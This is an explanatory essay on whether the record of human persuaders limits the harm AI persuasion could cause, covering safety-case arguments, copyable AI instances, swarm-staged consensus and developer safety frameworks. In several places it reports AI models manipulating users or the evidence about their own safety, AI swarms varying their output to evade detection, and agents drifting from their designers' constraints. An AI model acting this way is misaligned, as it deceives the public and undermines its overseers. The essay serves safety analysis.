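# Time, lifespan and reach: limits on human persuaders that AI lacks

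## Why a safety argument compares AI with human persuaders

Persuasion is the use of communication, without force, to try to change what another person believes or does. Most of it does no harm, but cult leaders have talked followers into suicide, swindlers have talked savers out of their money, and agitators have talked crowds into violence. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now hold a conversation with almost anyone about almost anything. This raises the question of how much harm such a system could do through conversation alone.

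One safety argument holds that if the worst human persuaders in history did only limited damage, an AI that persuades about as well should do no more. The comparison is appealing because history offers a great many human cases and only a few years of AI ones. But those people had to sleep, could address only one person or audience at a time, and eventually died, while a language model has none of these limits. Whether the difference matters depends on what kept the human damage down.

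### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is one tool for judging whether a powerful AI system is safe to release. People in nuclear power and air traffic control used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of how they could work for advanced AI. It defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the catastrophe even if it tried. A control argument is that the system might be able to, but measures are in place that would stop it. A trustworthiness argument uses evidence that the system would not cause the catastrophe although it could. A deference argument, which the paper reserves for much more powerful AI, relies on the judgment of credible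 AI advisers.

One practical advantage of inability arguments is that the developer does not need to know the system's goals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says early safety cases will probably rely on them. A developer lists the dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and argues that the system crosses none of them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies this approach to cyber attacks. But if AI keeps improving, systems will eventually cross the thresholds, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* concludes that developers will then have to argue that the dangerous capabilities will not lead to unacceptable harm.

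An AI system that can only talk could still do great harm through the people it talks to. The simplest inability argument overlooks this. It holds that a chatbot cannot do great harm because it has no hands to pull a trigger, mix a poison or open a valve. That premise no longer fits every system, since Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) adds controls for cases in which its model Claude takes physical actions on its own. But even a system that can only talk could give technical help to someone who already wants to do harm, and developers test for this when they measure whether a model would help a novice build a biological weapon. It could also persuade someone to want to do harm who did not want to before. A system could be unable to help in any weapons test and still do this, so a safety case based on the system's lack of hands must also address persuasion.

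### The yardstick argument

The human record can fill that gap. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. In all of recorded history, no human being has caused more than a certain amount of harm by words alone. Call that amount H.
2. The AI system persuades no better than the best human persuaders.
3. So if the system can only talk, the harm it can cause has the same ceiling, H.

This yardstick argument uses past human persuaders as a measure for AI. A critic can challenge its claim about history by asking what "by words alone" means, since a dictator who orders an invasion also uses only words. If dictators count, H, the ceiling on harm, runs to millions of deaths, which is not reassuring. If everyone who commanded an army, a state or a large organisation is left out, H is much lower, but that lower figure depends largely on the exclusion. The claim about skill is also doubtful,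 at least for written conversation, where AI models have now been more persuasive than expert humans in experiments.

Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows only if skill is what limited human persuaders. A medieval scribe could write a page as legible as a printed one, but the legibility of a page would not have shown how much more a printing press could produce.

Psychologists often split persuasion into reception, where a person takes in a message, and acceptance, where the person yields to it. A persuader's skill is roughly the share of conversations that get a listener through both steps. Persuader capacity is the number of conversations or hours of attention that the persuader can give in a period. As a first approximation, the harm a persuader causes is the number of conversations, times the share that succeed, times the harm each persuaded person goes on to do. Two equally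 skilled persuaders succeed in the same share of conversations but can differ in the other two factors.

In a hypothetical example, a man holds eight one-hour conversations a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years, which comes to 80,000 conversations. If one in a thousand leads the listener to do something harmful, his working life produces 80 harmful acts. An AI model with the same success rate that holds a million one-hour conversations at once produces 1,000 harmful acts in the first hour. The model is no more persuasive than the man, but the harm he can cause in a lifetime does not limit the harm it can cause.

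The multiplication is crude because it treats every listener as equally open to persuasion and every harmful act as independent of the others. Both assumptions are doubtful. A thousand isolated people who each do something foolish pose a different danger from a thousand people acting under one command. The audience, rather than the persuader's skill or capacity, may also have set H. Perhaps few people would ever yield to a call to violence, and perhaps families, police forces and rival voices stop most of those who do. If so, a persuader with a million times the capacity would soon run out of people to persuade, and H might remain a fairly good yardstick. The yardstick argument therefore depends on what actually stopped human persuaders from doing worse, which is a question of historical fact.

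### What limits a human and not a model

Four limits on human persuaders bear on that question.

- Hours. A person has to sleep, eat and rest, and can give close attention to others for only part of the day.
- One conversation at a time. A speaker can address a stadium or a radio audience, but cannot listen to each member of it, answer that person's particular doubts and remember the answer next week.
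- Death. A persuader's own work ends at death, if illness, prison or old age has not ended it sooner.
- Lieutenants. These are the people a human persuader must recruit and trust in order to extend his or her influence. They multiply the persuader's hours, at a price: they can misunderstand the message, quarrel over money or rank, break away, or go to the police.

Three properties of AI models correspond to these limits, though not one for one. Parallelism means that one model holds many separate conversations at once. Persistence means that a system keeps operating with the same aims or memory, without needing rest or being certain to die. Copyability means that an operator, or the system itself if it has the access, can cheaply make more running instances of the same model. These copies can act as something like lieutenants, but they don't need to be recruited and don't hold grudges.

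AI's advantages over human persuaders in time, lifespan and reach all have limits. Every running copy uses computing power that somebody pays for. A model has no natural lifespan, but a company can switch it off or erase its memory. Copies also share their faults, so a filter that catches one will probably catch the rest. However many copies it has, a system that can only talk would still need human helpers for any physical task, and those helpers can be unreliable.

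AI also differs from human persuaders in throughput, the amount of content a persuader delivers per minute of conversation, because a model can put together facts and arguments faster than a person can. High throughput might make each conversation more likely to succeed, in which case it belongs with skill. It differs from parallelism because it does not increase the number of people reached.

### Past cases as a guide to new ones

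The yardstick argument is an example of a common way of reasoning, in which people estimate how likely or how bad a new case will be by looking at a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. But every case belongs to many sets. A sixty-year-old who smokes and cycles to work has one estimated risk of a heart attack when compared with smokers and another when compared with cyclists. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the data do not solve it, because someone must first decide which similarities matter.

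Possible comparisons for a talking AI include lone charismatic individuals, organised movements, mass media, and senders of automated junk mail, each with a different worst case. The yardstick argument uses individual humans as the comparison, on the ground that an AI model in conversation does what an individual does. Someone who thinks an AI's reach matters more than its conversational manner would use mass media instead and get a different worst case.

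The argument also depends on the severity tail, the least well-known part of the record. The tail consists of the rare, worst outcomes in a distribution of harms, and H is the most extreme one observed. Even without new technology, the largest case so far is a shaky estimate of the largest case possible, and new technology can change the tail.

In a tail shift, the worst outcomes become larger or more frequent, but the past record still guides the estimate. For example, a river town might have a century of flood marks on its town hall wall. If builders pave the farmland upstream, rain runs off faster, so floods come more often and the worst ones rise higher. The old marks are then too low, but an engineer who knows how much land they have paved can adjust the marks, because the floods still come from rain.

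Now suppose a power company builds a dam above the same town. If the dam fails on a dry summer day, the town will flood in a way it never has before. The hundred years of marks on the wall can't be used to estimate how often that happens or how high the water gets. This is a break of the reference class, meaning that harm arises in a way the past cases could not show, so their frequencies and their maximum no longer guide the estimate.

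A tail shift would weaken the yardstick argument, but a developer could still take the ceiling from the human record, raise it by some factor for AI's greater capacity, and ask whether the result is tolerable. After a break, the human record would no longer provide a ceiling to raise, and a safety case would have to rest on control or trustworthiness. Greater capacity does not settle which of the two has happened. More conversations of a familiar kind look like a tail shift, but a million conversations coordinated by one system, each adjusted to its listener in light of all the others, might be closer to a break.

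### How the leading developers treat persuasion

Companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test for and what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. The place of persuasion in these frameworks is unsettled.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and rated each from low to critical. It was removed in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The company's reasons were that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria and that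 many of them need solutions at the level of society. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these reasons in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds them wholly unconvincing. Two of the criteria call for a comparison with human persuaders. Asking whether AI persuasion is "net new" is close to asking whether it goes beyond what human persuaders have done, and whether its harm could be sudden depends heavily on how many people an AI can talk to at once.

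OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. The document lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it. In a safety case this would be a control argument, because it doesn't claim that the model is incapable of manipulation. The document also describes severe harm partly as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which suits an explosion better than small harms spread over a million conversations. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's main document,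 but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way, prompted by a cyber threshold and not by persuasion.

Google DeepMind has come closest to a real threshold. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with it, reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. "Additional" means relative to a world without generative AI, so the baseline also includes human persuaders. Google treats a model below all its thresholds as an acceptable risk because it should lack the necessary capabilities, which is purely an inability argument. Google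 requires a safety case once a model reaches a critical level, and it lists the scope of the release and the history of related events as factors to weigh only in the assessment at that stage.

The company's published test design mainly measures persuasive skill. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study that recruits participants, records their attitudes, randomly assigns them to an AI that tries to steer them or to a comparison without AI, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour again. Such an experiment can show how far a conversation moves a person, but not how many people a model could reach in a month. Google also recommends only moderate protection against theft for models at the manipulation threshold, partly because of the "lower velocity" of harm in these scenarios. That judgment is sound if AI manipulation spreads at the pace of human persuasion, but less so if one model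 can work on a whole population at once.

Anthropic sets no threshold for persuasion. A footnote in the May 2025 version of its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but called the capability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". The version in force since July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research. It discusses manipulation mainly as something a misaligned model might do to its users or to the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic accepts that a developer's case about sabotage by such a model may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations".

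Deliberate persuasion campaigns fall under Anthropic's rules for customers instead. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It combined its scattered prohibitions into a new section on deceptive campaigns, which took effect on 12 November. Those rules apply to the people who direct a model, so they would not cover a model that manipulated its users without being asked to.

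Safety frameworks built from lists of known dangers have particular difficulty when AI is no longer comparable to human persuaders, because the harm would come by a route nobody had listed. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that predates the 2026 versions of the frameworks, gave most developers scores near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

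## The case that AI falls outside the human record

The writers who first argued that AI would escape human limits were concerned less with persuasion than with what a mind running on a computer could do that a human mind could not. Their answers apply to persuasion because talking to people is one of the jobs such a mind could do many times over. Most of their reasoning also holds for a mind no cleverer than a person, which is the level of skill the yardstick argument assumes.

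### Cheap copies

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) compares raising a human worker with copying a digital one. A child takes nine months to gestate and two or three decades to become productive, and raising one in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. Copying a digital mind is quick and costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it. Designers could also leave out boredom and fatigue. Human groups struggle to cooperate even when they share a goal, because each member gains by leaving the effort to the rest. Copies built without self-interest would not have that problem. Once one copy had mastered a skill, it could pass it to all the others.

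The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, puts the cost of another copy of an AI at near zero, excluding hardware. In *Superintelligence* (2014), excerpted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he adds that brains tire after a few hours and start to decay after a few decades, while microprocessors do neither. Bostrom calls a group of near-identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan". He imagines a billion copies synchronising their databases, so that each knows what any of them learned in the previous hour.

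Both men were describing machines that did not yet exist, and current language models only partly fit the description. An operator can copy them, and they do not tire. But a language model usually does not change during a conversation, so the operator has to store the results of each conversation and give them to the other copies, or train a new version on them.

### A lifetime of conversations

A human persuader who talked for 14 hours a day, every day of the year, in half-hour conversations would have 28 conversations a day, about 10,000 a year and about 409,000 in 40 years. Real careers include far fewer. The 19 professional canvassers whom Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited from a British fundraising firm for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had a median career total of about 10,000 conversations.

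If a million instances of one model each held a half-hour conversation at the same time, they would exceed the 409,000 conversations of that superhuman lifetime in half an hour. In a day they would hold 48 million conversations, or about 117 such lifetimes. A million simultaneous conversations is a realistic number. A week has 336 half-hours, so if 336 million people each talked to a model for half an hour a week, an average of a million conversations would be open at any moment. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week.

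Far fewer copies would be enough to beat the human. Sotala conservatively estimated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hacked computers, assuming it hacked no better than the best malware authors of the time. Working round the clock, those copies would hold 576,000 half-hour conversations a day, more than the human manages in 40 years.

At the other extreme is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) imagines the first AI system able to do almost any job a person can do remotely. He estimates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He argues that such a population could be dangerous even if no copy were more capable than a skilled human.

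By "defeat" Karnofsky means that AIs could kill, enslave or contain everyone, and he explicitly excludes subtle manipulation. He mentions persuasion as one way AIs could recruit human allies, alongside threats and promises. His estimate therefore supports the claim about numbers, but it does not show what those numbers could achieve by talk alone. It also raises a difficulty for the view, because the AIs would run out of listeners long before they used all their capacity. If 300 million copies did nothing but hold half-hour conversations, they would hold 14.4 billion a day, more than one for every person alive.

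### The old trade-off between reach and dialogue

Until recently, a persuader could reach millions with a speech, pamphlet or broadcast, or answer one listener's objections in conversation, but doing both meant hiring more people to do the talking. People who place AI outside the human record argue that it ends this trade-off, since one model can answer each of a million people separately. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, compares bots with print, the telegraph and radio, and warns that bots can "mass-produce intimacy".

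BJ Fogg's *Mass Interpersonal Persuasion* (2008) claimed that the trade-off between reach and personal contact had ended on Facebook, where users had begun to pass applications on to their friends. According to the blog open2learn, Fogg considered this the most significant advance in persuasion since radio. But the applications did not hold conversations. The personal contact came from friends inviting friends, so the persuader still depended on other people. A chatbot can talk with each person directly, which is a good reason to take the claim more seriously for AI than for Facebook.

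*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much persuaders lost by giving up dialogue. British adults either talked with an AI model about a political issue or read a 200-word persuasive message that the model had written. The conversation shifted opinions 41 per cent more than the message with one model and 52 per cent more with another, so the message kept 71 per cent and 66 per cent of the conversation's effect, respectively.

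That result supports the view less than it first appears to. If a short text has about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, a pamphleteer who reached a million readers lost only a third of the effect on each of them. AI's advantage is then a million to one over a lone talker, but about one and a half to one over a mass medium.

The experiment probably overstates how persuasive pamphlets are, though. Its participants had agreed to read what they were given, whereas most people throw pamphlets away. It also measured opinions on political issues, and talking a person out of their savings or into a cult usually means answering that person's own doubts over weeks. The trade-off may have mattered little to propagandists but a great deal to swindlers.

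### Testing and learning

Copies of an AI can also learn what works faster than any person could. Suppose a new opening line raises a persuader's success rate from 10 in 1,000 conversations to 12 in 1,000. Testing the line would take about 43,000 conversations with each version, or some 85,000 in all, by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference). A canvasser who has 10,000 conversations in a career could never learn whether the new line was better. The tireless persuader who talks for 14 hours a day would need more than eight years. A million instances could run eleven such tests in half an hour, and every copy could then use the lines that worked best.

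Hackenburg and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale in their 2025 experiments. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most, then had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This made openly available models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive, from a base of roughly 6 points for the smaller ones. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, so pooled experience may add less to a model that is already persuasive.

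Fast learning also depends on fast results. An operator sees a click, a donation or a changed survey answer at once. Someone trying to learn which words lead people to violence would see very few successes, often months later. The advantage is therefore largest for fraud and political messaging, and much smaller for the rarest and worst harms.

### More of the same harm, or a new kind

The argument so far could be about quantity alone, which would support a tail shift, with more fraud, radicalisation or suicides of the sort that human persuaders have caused. The stronger claim is that AI could cause a different kind of harm, one that no single human could attempt.

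*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, including Bostrom, *Science*, January 2026) gives the most developed example. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One adversary could run thousands of such personas. Older networks of fake accounts could be spotted because they posted the same text at the same moment, but a swarm could vary its slang, opinions and posting times.

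Some researchers worry most that AI swarms could create synthetic consensus. People reasonably judge what is normal or true partly by what others around them seem to think, because many independent opinions are better evidence than one. A swarm could place seemingly unconnected personas in many communities, all reaching the same view, and each listener would then mistake one actor's opinion for a crowd's. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, in UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), describes this as "the illusion that 'everyone agrees,' engineered at scale".

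Multiplying conversations, success rate and harm per convert no longer works as a yardstick when several personas stage a consensus. Each persona makes the others more convincing, so the success rate rises with the number of personas. One person talking to a thousand people in turn cannot produce that effect, however charismatic they are.

Schroeder and colleagues describe other harms of this sort. Thousands of personas could abuse a journalist or election official in ways that look spontaneous, until the target withdraws from public life. An operator could also fill the web with fabricated chatter so that future AI models learn from it, and networks of pro-Kremlin sites with few human readers appear to be doing this already. Past cult leaders could not have tried to influence a machine that would later talk to millions of people.

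The case is less clear for human organisations, which might have been able to try these things. Bach argued in 2010 that companies, churches and governments are already more powerful agents than any individual, and that advanced AI would make organisations stronger without making them fundamentally different. Sotala replied that organisations become less efficient as they grow, that small interest groups take over their goals, and that their members cannot share skills as copies of an AI can. Bostrom makes the related point that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

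Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their best few models, "basically 10 minds" would make almost every decision. A million human canvassers would differ in their beliefs and in what they were willing to say, and some would refuse the work or talk to a newspaper. A million copies of one model would lean the same way, and their operator could do without the lieutenants whom a human leader has to trust.

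In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to stage consensus on Twitter during the American presidential election by paying staff to run fake accounts. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite the operation as an example of how cost, pace and slow revision limit human-run campaigns, though they do not attribute its poor results to those limits alone. The case can also support the conclusion that strangers on the internet do not persuade people much, whether they are human or AI.

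According to the same article, the harms it describes depend on how platforms rank content and police accounts. It also raises a doubt about coordination, since agents that interact for long periods may develop their own norms and drop the constraints their designers gave them. A swarm that drifts like this would be harder to control, but also a less reliable tool than Bostrom's copy clan.

### Were conversations ever scarce?

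The strongest reply to all of this is that AI's extra capacity matters only if a lack of capacity was limiting persuasion. Most of the support for this reply comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose own results favour AI. Platforms control who can send messages to whom, and will probably check identities more strictly as AI improves. People have limited attention and settled attitudes, and AI does not obviously remove either constraint. The study's participants were paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would do with a stranger who wanted to change their politics.

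People who hold this view can answer that AI doesn't need to seek out listeners, because hundreds of millions of people choose to open a chatbot every week. This answer is stronger if the danger is that a popular model itself manipulates its users than if it is an outside propagandist, who would still have to get people's attention.

They can also point to the need for repetition. In the same experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 points about ten months later. A persuader who wants to keep people persuaded has to come back, and a human has time to do that with only a few people. The tireless persuader with 28 conversations a day could talk to 196 people for half an hour each week. A million AI instances could do the same for 336 million. Friends and partners probably shape opinions more than strangers do because they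 are there every week, and no human could be there every week for a whole population.

Those who make this case can also point to rarity. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would yield to a call to violence. A human who held 409,000 conversations in a lifetime with people chosen at random would reach about four of them, while a model that talked to 336 million people would reach 3,360. On this reasoning, the rarer susceptible people are, the more it matters how many people a persuader can talk to.

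But well-known human persuaders, such as famous preachers, could wait for susceptible people to come to them, and some people crossed continents to do so. Fame therefore helped persuaders reach the susceptible, as a million parallel conversations would. If lack of time limited the most dangerous persuaders of the past, they should have had more willing followers than they could attend to, and should have done more harm whenever they found a way to make their time go further.

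## The case that AI only raises the upper end of the human range

Two separate arguments support the view that AI stays within the range of what humans have already achieved. The first, and the only reassuring one, is that persuaders have always run short of willing listeners before they ran short of time, so unlimited time would gain a persuader little. The second is that churches, parties and broadcasters overcame the limits on a lone persuader long ago, so AI's capacity is nothing new.

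### Attention is the scarce good

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay, quoted in *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Information uses up its recipients' attention, so the more there is, the less attention each item can get. AI greatly increases the supply of conversation, but listeners still have the same number of hours in a day.

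In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller (1992) separated reception from acceptance, so the chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they take it in times the chance that they then accept it. If one person in 100 takes in a message and one in 20 of those accepts it, the message changes 5 minds in every 10,000. A persuader with twice the skill would change 10, and one who never failed would change 100, which is the limit unless more people take in the message.

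The lecture notes *John Zaller's RAS Model* set out two of Zaller's axioms that together imply another obstacle to persuasion. People who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. People resist arguments that clash with their existing leanings only if they know enough to notice the clash. So messages mostly miss the people who would be easiest to persuade, and the people who follow them most closely are best able to resist them.

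*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured both how much a chatbot shifts people's opinions and how many people choose to talk to it. In two survey experiments with about 10,000 participants, a short chat with an AI model shifted opinions about as much as a campaign video did. The researchers then ran adverts on Meta's social media platforms, offering people $1 to talk with the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (fewer than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

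Chen and colleagues estimate that the same advert, shown to 130 million American adults, would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. A million AI instances could hold all of those conversations within an hour, but there would then be no one left for them to talk to. Over their careers, 110 human canvassers could hold the same number, at a typical 10,000 conversations each.

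The costs support the same conclusion. An earlier version of the advert, without the payment, cost about $3.63 for every conversation it produced, while the AI's side cost about five cents. Making the AI free would have cut the cost of each conversation by little more than 1 per cent, because nearly all the money went on getting somebody to talk.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary video adverts, but that comparison is fragile. They assumed that a video has only 1 per cent of its laboratory effect in real life, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they surveyed. The median guess, 14 per cent, would cut the cost per voter persuaded by video to about $7. They applied no such discount to the chatbot. The low response to the adverts does not depend on these assumptions.

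### Why listeners are hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are better at judging what others tell them than their reputation suggests. He reasons that if listening to others had usually left people worse off, humans would have evolved to ignore one another, as chimpanzees largely ignore a pointing finger. Listening usually benefits people, he argues, because they check what they hear against what they already believe and ask whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier calls this "open vigilance", and *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) concludes that it makes people "largely immune to mass persuasion".

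Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, asked Mercier about AI that floods the internet with articles, AI that writes better than any human advocate, and AI that tailors its case to each reader. Mercier gave much the same answer each time. He said an opinion piece costs a few thousand dollars to commission and far more to put in front of readers, and perhaps one in a hundred people who click on it will finish it. Even a book more persuasive than any human could write would find few readers, he said, and most of them would already have strong views.

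Mercier also expects honest writers to use the same tools. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) roughly estimate that AI would have to improve the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance, because people see so much more reliable news.

This argument is strong for articles and adverts but weaker for conversation. Mercier says that people ignore much of what they read partly because they can't argue with the writer, whereas among friends and colleagues they mostly change their minds when they should. He grants that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade many more readers if he could talk to each of them, and that 20-minute doorstep conversations about transgender rights have had a small but measurable effect. He objects that such conversations are hard to scale up. Language models have since made them easy to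 supply, so his remaining objection is that people do not have time for them.

Vigilance also depends on who is talking. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s, a scientist urged participants to give another person what looked like increasingly severe electric shocks. Textbooks report that about 60 per cent went to the highest voltage. Mercier considers that figure inflated, because the participants who suspected a setup were the most likely to comply. Among those who had no doubts, about a quarter went that far, and only after a prestigious scientist had argued with them at length. That is still a lot of people, and if a chatbot ever had the authority of a Yale scientist, vigilance would offer much less protection against it than against a pamphlet.

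### Winning the argument and getting a hearing

In 2023, sceptics could still doubt that AI was especially persuasive. That became much harder after Hackenburg and colleagues showed AI models beating champion debaters and professional canvassers. Two writers have since restated the audience argument while accepting this result.

Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Karthik Tadepalli similarly says that AIs "can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer for long conversations, probably don't hold their views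 very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. A canvasser, by contrast, has to start talking before the door closes. Tadepalli adds that AI made little visible difference to the 2026 American midterm elections or to foreign influence operations.

Even a very skilled persuader might not make up for limited reach. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An ordinary message with a huge audience therefore usually persuades more people than a brilliant one with an ordinary audience.

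*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reaches a similar judgment about persuasive skill itself. Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional across a range of skills that includes relationship-building, deception and mass persuasion as well as debate. That ranking gives more weight to AI's apparently small impact in the world than to the experiments. But the impact could also be small because few people have yet tried hard to persuade with AI, and Linch acknowledges that experiments may understate what the models can do.

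Nearly all of this evidence concerns political opinions, and Tadepalli explicitly limits the claim to politics and social media. An election campaign fails if it moves only one voter in 10,000, but a persuader who wanted to cause deaths might need far fewer converts. The audience argument is therefore better at explaining why AI has not swung elections than at ruling out the rare, severe harms that the yardstick argument is about.

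### When the listener starts the conversation

The best reply to the audience argument is that people choose to open a popular chatbot, whereas Chen and colleagues' adverts reached people who had come to a social network for something else. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility that AI might form relationships with people at scale and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative". Chatbots are now so widely used that forming relationships at scale, which is the hard part according to the audience argument, no longer looks far-fetched.

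Outside persuaders may buy a place in these conversations. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would soon test advertising in the free version of ChatGPT, and *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon had already put adverts into their AI products. Advertisers in a chatbot still pay for attention, but they reach people who are already in a conversation and have just said what they want.

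These users may also be less guarded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people believe that an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

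Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on immigration policy and found no difference between a chatbot that called itself human and one that called itself an AI. The topics may explain the conflict. People have more practice defending their views on immigration than on exercise, and they may defend them whether the persuader is a human or an AI. If so, Tomaino's effect matters most for subjects on which people have no settled view, which could include an unfamiliar investment or a new spiritual teaching.

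A warning can restore people's vigilance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 participants in total, in which a brief general warning about AI persuasion made people harder to sway. The warning draws on an old finding that people resist persuasion more when they recognise it. This defence is simple, but somebody has to give the warning, and an operator who wanted to manipulate its users would not.

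The reply also has a limit, because having an audience makes persuasion possible but does not give a chatbot a free choice of subject. A person who asks it for a recipe may leave if it starts to preach.

### Persuaders who never worked alone

The organisations argument is that AI should be compared with human movements, because the most influential persuaders in history rarely worked alone. A canvassing campaign holds thousands of conversations in parallel, and a church can persist in the same aims for centuries. A catechism or training manual lets new recruits repeat the message, which is a slow form of copying. A broadcaster can speak to millions of people at once. On this view, the human range already includes persuaders with enormous capacity.

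Nobody seems to have made this argument in full, but parts of it are familiar. Bach claims that churches, companies and governments are already more powerful than any individual. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) revised his earlier account of public opinion to give a central place to parties, which he describes as coalitions of interest groups and activists that assemble blocs of voters. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary campaign methods were easier to scale up than chatbots. In *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI*, Kremidas-Courtney (2026) likens chatbots to millions of trained case officers, the intelligence staff who recruit and run spies. He means this as a warning, but he is still comparing chatbots to a very large human organisation.

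A million AI instances working around the clock could hold 48 million half-hour conversations in a day. A canvasser who worked eight hours without a break could hold 16, so it would take three million canvassers to match them. No election campaign employs that many people, but the largest churches and ruling parties have had far more members.

If movements are the right comparison, an AI that could do no more harm than the worst human movement would still pose an intolerable risk. Hong Xiuquan, a failed candidate for the Chinese civil service who came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus, began with little except a message. His followers fought the Taiping civil war of 1850 to 1864, in which at least 20 million people died by most estimates.

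Armies, hunger and disease caused the deaths in the Taiping Rebellion. Movements have had soldiers, land and taxes as well as preachers, so their record overstates what talk alone can do. But Hong Xiuquan acquired his army by persuading people to join it, and an AI that talks to people could in principle do the same.

Mercier argues that people usually join a new religious group because they get along with its members and gain something practical from belonging, and much less because of its doctrine. If he is right, a movement's strength lies partly in its meals, meetings and marriages, which a million separate conversations with an AI would not reproduce. An AI could offer companionship and introduce its users to one another, but it would then be building an organisation with human members and would face some of an organisation's problems.

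### Slow, costly and able to refuse

The best reply to the organisations argument is that human organisations grew slowly, because they had to find, train, pay and trust their people. Hong preached for several years before the fighting began, and a delay like that gives rivals time to organise, families time to intervene and the authorities time to act. An AI operator could hold as many conversations as three million canvassers as soon as it had the computing power and the listeners.

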